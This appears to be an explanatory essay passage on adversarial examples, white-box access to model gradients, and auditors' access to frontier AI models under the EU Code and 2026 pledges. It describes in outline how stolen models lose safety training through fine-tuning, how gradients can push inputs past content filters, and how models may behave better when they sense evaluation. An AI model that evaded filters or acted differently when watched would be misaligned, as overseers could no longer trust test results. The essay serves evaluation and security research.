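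Their case for combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training is stronger. The combined network did best in every row of the table except L2 PGD, and its 13-point lead over ordinary adversarial training after all of AutoAttack is too large to dismiss. Square Attack, run after the gradient-based attacks, lowered its accuracy by only 3 more points, compared with 2 for ordinary adversarial training, so a random search found little that those attacks had missed. But some masking remains under L2 PGD, where examples made on the ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the combined network's accuracy to 22.56%, while examples made with its own gradients reduced it only to 46.91%.

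The experiments also don't show that reinforcement learning caused the improvement. Zou and colleagues trained the reinforcement learning networks for 2,000 passes through the data and the others for 100, so the combined network may have improved because it trained on many more adversarial examples. A fair comparison would give ordinary adversarial training the same number of passes. The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, where the combined network scored 15.14% after all of AutoAttack and ordinary adversarial training scored 13.95%. Zou and colleagues leave attacks designed for their networks to future work. One such attack could start from an adversarial example computed on an ordinary network and refine it using the target network's logit margin.

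## Who has white-box access in practice?

A model's developer always has white-box access, because training a network requires its parameters. Other people can get it if the developer publishes the weights or installs the model on a device they own, or if they steal the model. All of these people can compute exact gradients. The developer may also give outside evaluators access, but they often can't compute exact gradients because the developer decides how much of the model they see.

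### Published, installed and stolen models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its gradients, so the main obstacle to white-box access for these models is hardware. A small image classifier fits easily on a laptop, but a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the backward pass needs more memory for intermediate values.

Published models are also fairly close to the best private ones. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its index of overall capability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber capabilities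 at 6 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but the private benchmarks behind that figure may exaggerate the gap if the companies hosting the open models ran them badly.

These estimates compare what the models can do, which is only loosely related to how well an attack transfers between them. In the road sign experiments of Papernot and colleagues, a less accurate surrogate did as well as more accurate ones. Results for vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, are mixed. Image perturbations computed on open models have made closed commercial models describe a picture wrongly, but images optimised to make an open model comply with harmful requests have transferred to other models much less reliably.

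A phone app that classifies images without an internet connection has to store the model on the phone. Researchers who unpacked Android apps found many unencrypted models. Encryption makes copying harder, but the phone has to decrypt the model to run it, so an owner with full control of the phone may be able to copy it from memory. The file often contains only what the phone needs for the forward pass, with the weights rounded to save space. The attacker then has to rebuild the network in software that can differentiate it and work around the rounding.

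Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same white-box access as its developer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) mentions the image generator Stable Diffusion as a model whose weights leaked. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights as valuable targets for cyberattackers, including well-resourced states, and asks developers to guard against insiders as well as outsiders. A little fine-tuning can remove most of a stolen language model's safety training, so the thief doesn't need adversarial examples to make their own copy misbehave. The gradients would be more useful for attacking the copy that the developer still runs, for instance to get an input past a company's content filter.

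### Do real attackers compute gradients?

People who could compute gradients may not bother. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no evidence of a real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found evasion techniques known for decades.

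But the phishing sample could easily have missed a good gradient-based attack. It contained pages close to the detector's decision boundary, and a strong attack would push a page well past it. The detector would have classified such a page as harmless with high confidence, so no expert would have looked at it. An incident database has a similar weakness, because somebody has to notice an attack before they can report it.

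Their other evidence concerns the effort an attack takes. Facebook's spam detection system has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block attacks that need many queries, and few events reach the deep networks at the bottom. Spammers have to get past every layer, and they get no immediate response from which to estimate a gradient.

In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, a large difference in time that the ranking by queries did not reflect. Apruzzese and colleagues found that research papers never counted human effort among the resources an attack requires. They also concede that they cannot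 yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders have neither the gradients nor a practical way to query such a system, and many of its features depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper uses this to argue for its own lightweight defence over more resource-intensive ones.

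Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also question the limit on the size of the perturbation. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing can crop the picture, since their viewers will accept a visible change.

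Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained with projected gradient descent (PGD). Nobody had yet broken this network within its L-infinity limit, but its accuracy fell to 0% when Gilmer and colleagues changed the background freely and left the digit readable. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle. This needed no access to the weights, and the network made a mistake after a median of six queries.

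Ian Goodfellow, who helped invent the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), co-authored the paper but disagreed with part of it. His colleagues argued that a defence which causes more mistakes on ordinary test images should make a system easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that security depends on how easily an attacker can find a mistake and repeat it. FGSM images are a vanishingly small share of all possible images, but an attacker who computes one will very probably cause an error on most undefended networks.

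### Testing for the worst case

White-box testing is worthwhile even if few attackers compute gradients. In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) similarly recommends testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. It also treats worst-case robustness as worth measuring even when no real attacker is expected.

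A model's weights make a poor secret key because anyone who owns a device with the model on it may be able to copy them. A company can replace a leaked cipher key in moments, but replacing leaked weights means training a new network. Adversarial examples computed on the old network may still work on the new one.

Weak tests have also misled researchers many times. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that three later papers showed to be less robust than first reported. Athalye and colleagues, who wrote one of those papers, argue that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A white-box test partly substitutes for those future attacks because it gives the tester an advantage that today's attackers may lack.

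An attacker without gradients may also be able to carry out a slower version of the same attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack, which uses the gradient to shortlist changes and then tries them. The paper assumes that an attacker without gradients would pick changes at random and keep the best. Its tests suggest that this attacker would have to try more changes, since the gradient was good at identifying the ones that mattered.

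Incident reports and phishing samples are evidence of how likely an attack is on particular systems in particular years, but they can't show that a model would withstand one. A white-box test gives an upper limit on a model's accuracy against the worst perturbation within a chosen $\epsilon$, however rare attackers are. It doesn't cover attacks outside that range, such as putting a bag over a stop sign.

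A developer choosing between two models needs both kinds of evidence. Suppose that a share $p$ of all inputs comes from attackers who use exactly the tested attack. If a defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs by $c$ percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by $g$ points, it reduces the total number of mistakes when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

In You and Lee's CIFAR-10 results, ten-step PGD training has a $c$ of 13.11 and a $g$ of 48.33 under AutoAttack, so the defence is worthwhile only if attackers supply more than 21% of the inputs. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to 2.6%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison in which one defence was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The realists probably have the better argument for a photo-sorting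 app. A spam filter or malware detector receives hostile inputs all day, although few of them may be made using gradients.

### Why auditors ask for gradients

An external auditor tests a company's model for risks and reports to the company, a regulator or the public. The developer can give the auditor the model's gradients, so the objection that real outsiders lack them is weaker here. Auditors also want to know the worst a model might do, which random queries are unlikely to reveal.

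Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access miss too much. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. In vision models, gradient-based attacks find weaknesses far more effectively than unguided search, and many black-box attacks get the same information more slowly.

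The advantage of white-box access is less clear for language models, because text is discrete and some black-box methods are competitive. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the two kinds of attack find different failures. Black-box methods often produce readable prompts, while gradient-based searches produce apparent nonsense that a person would be unlikely to try. Auditors with white-box access can also perturb the model's hidden activations instead of its input. Activations are continuous, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly, and the backward pass doesn't have to go all the way to the input. Resistance to these attacks is stronger evidence of safety, though researchers are still developing the method.

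*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight than Casper and colleagues do on the merits of black-box access. Such access lets auditors test the actual system, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

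Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the organisation AVERI, argues that evaluators also need white-box access because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. When Anthropic examined the internal activations of its model Mythos Preview, it found unspoken signs of this awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Apollo Research therefore includes intermediate activations, but not gradients, in the minimum access that evaluators should receive. An evaluator can record activations during a forward pass, so a developer could grant this request without allowing anyone to compute gradients. But Apollo Research also wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own, which would include gradients wherever the developer's evaluators relied on them.

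Outside evaluators usually get less than white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that companies often let them only query the model, sometimes with a view of its written reasoning. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is little time to develop a new attack even with full access.

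### Gradients without the weights

Developers worry that deeper access will leak trade secrets or the model itself. In its 2023 *NTIA Comment* to the US government, Anthropic asked for auditors who can protect intellectual property, because the theft of that property could threaten national security. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and that supervising evaluators takes up staff time. The researchers think companies can probably manage these problems with safeguards that other industries already use.

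One solution is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The model stays on the developer's servers, and auditors use an interface to run any white-box procedure, including gradient-based attacks, but can't copy the parameters. In another version, auditors get complete access to a mock model, write and debug their tests on it, then send the code to the developer to run on the real model.

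An interface that returns raw gradients is not completely safe, since Milli and colleagues were able to copy a small digit classifier from a handful of them. An auditor who ran 50 steps of PGD on 1,000 images would receive 50,000 gradients. The risk would be smaller if the whole attack ran on the developer's servers and the auditor received only the finished images and the model's answers. Casper and colleagues say that sharing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, but that the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct parameters, so withholding the weights doesn't guarantee security. They suggest a process in which developers can object to particular requests and someone else decides.

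If an auditor runs tests on the developer's servers, the developer could read the test code and train the model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that would protect both sides. According to Charnock and colleagues, these methods probably need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before companies can rely on them for large models.

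Auditors could instead work at the developer's offices, in a secure room with unrestricted access to the model. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's on-site inspections of nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, both standard in financial auditing, would discourage leaks. Know-how may be more likely to leak through the company's own employees, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

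### What the EU Code and the 2026 pledges cover

Under Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), teams evaluating general-purpose AI models must have adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and other technical details. Companies must also consider the security risks of deeper access and take suitable precautions. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

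Apollo Research describes this list as applying to in-house evaluators, but Appendix 3.5 extends adequate access to independent outside evaluators and refers back to the same list. Outside evaluators' access is subject to a separate security provision. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), in its summary of the Code, accurately gives gradients as an example of adequate access, but the phrase "as appropriate" allows a company to decide that a particular evaluation doesn't need gradients.

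Charnock and colleagues try to define "appropriate". The Code allows the word to refer to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, and the researchers match each with a level of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Gradients? | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | No | Best practice |
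| AL2 | Also limited internals, such as activations and logits, and fine-tuning on custom data | No | State of the art |
| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tuning with a custom loss | Yes | More innovative |

On this reading, a company could meet the current state of the art without letting outsiders compute gradients. The match is the authors' interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. Another part of the Code points towards deeper access in some cases. Evaluators must be at least as able as likely misusers to draw out a model's capabilities. If a company plans to publish the weights, those misusers will be able to compute gradients, so it would be hard to argue that evaluators shouldn't be.

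In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could run gradient-based attacks on a company's own machines, without the weights leaving the company. But the company could still restrict them to queries, so the pledges would provide white-box access only if the terms of each placement let evaluators run a backward pass through the model.
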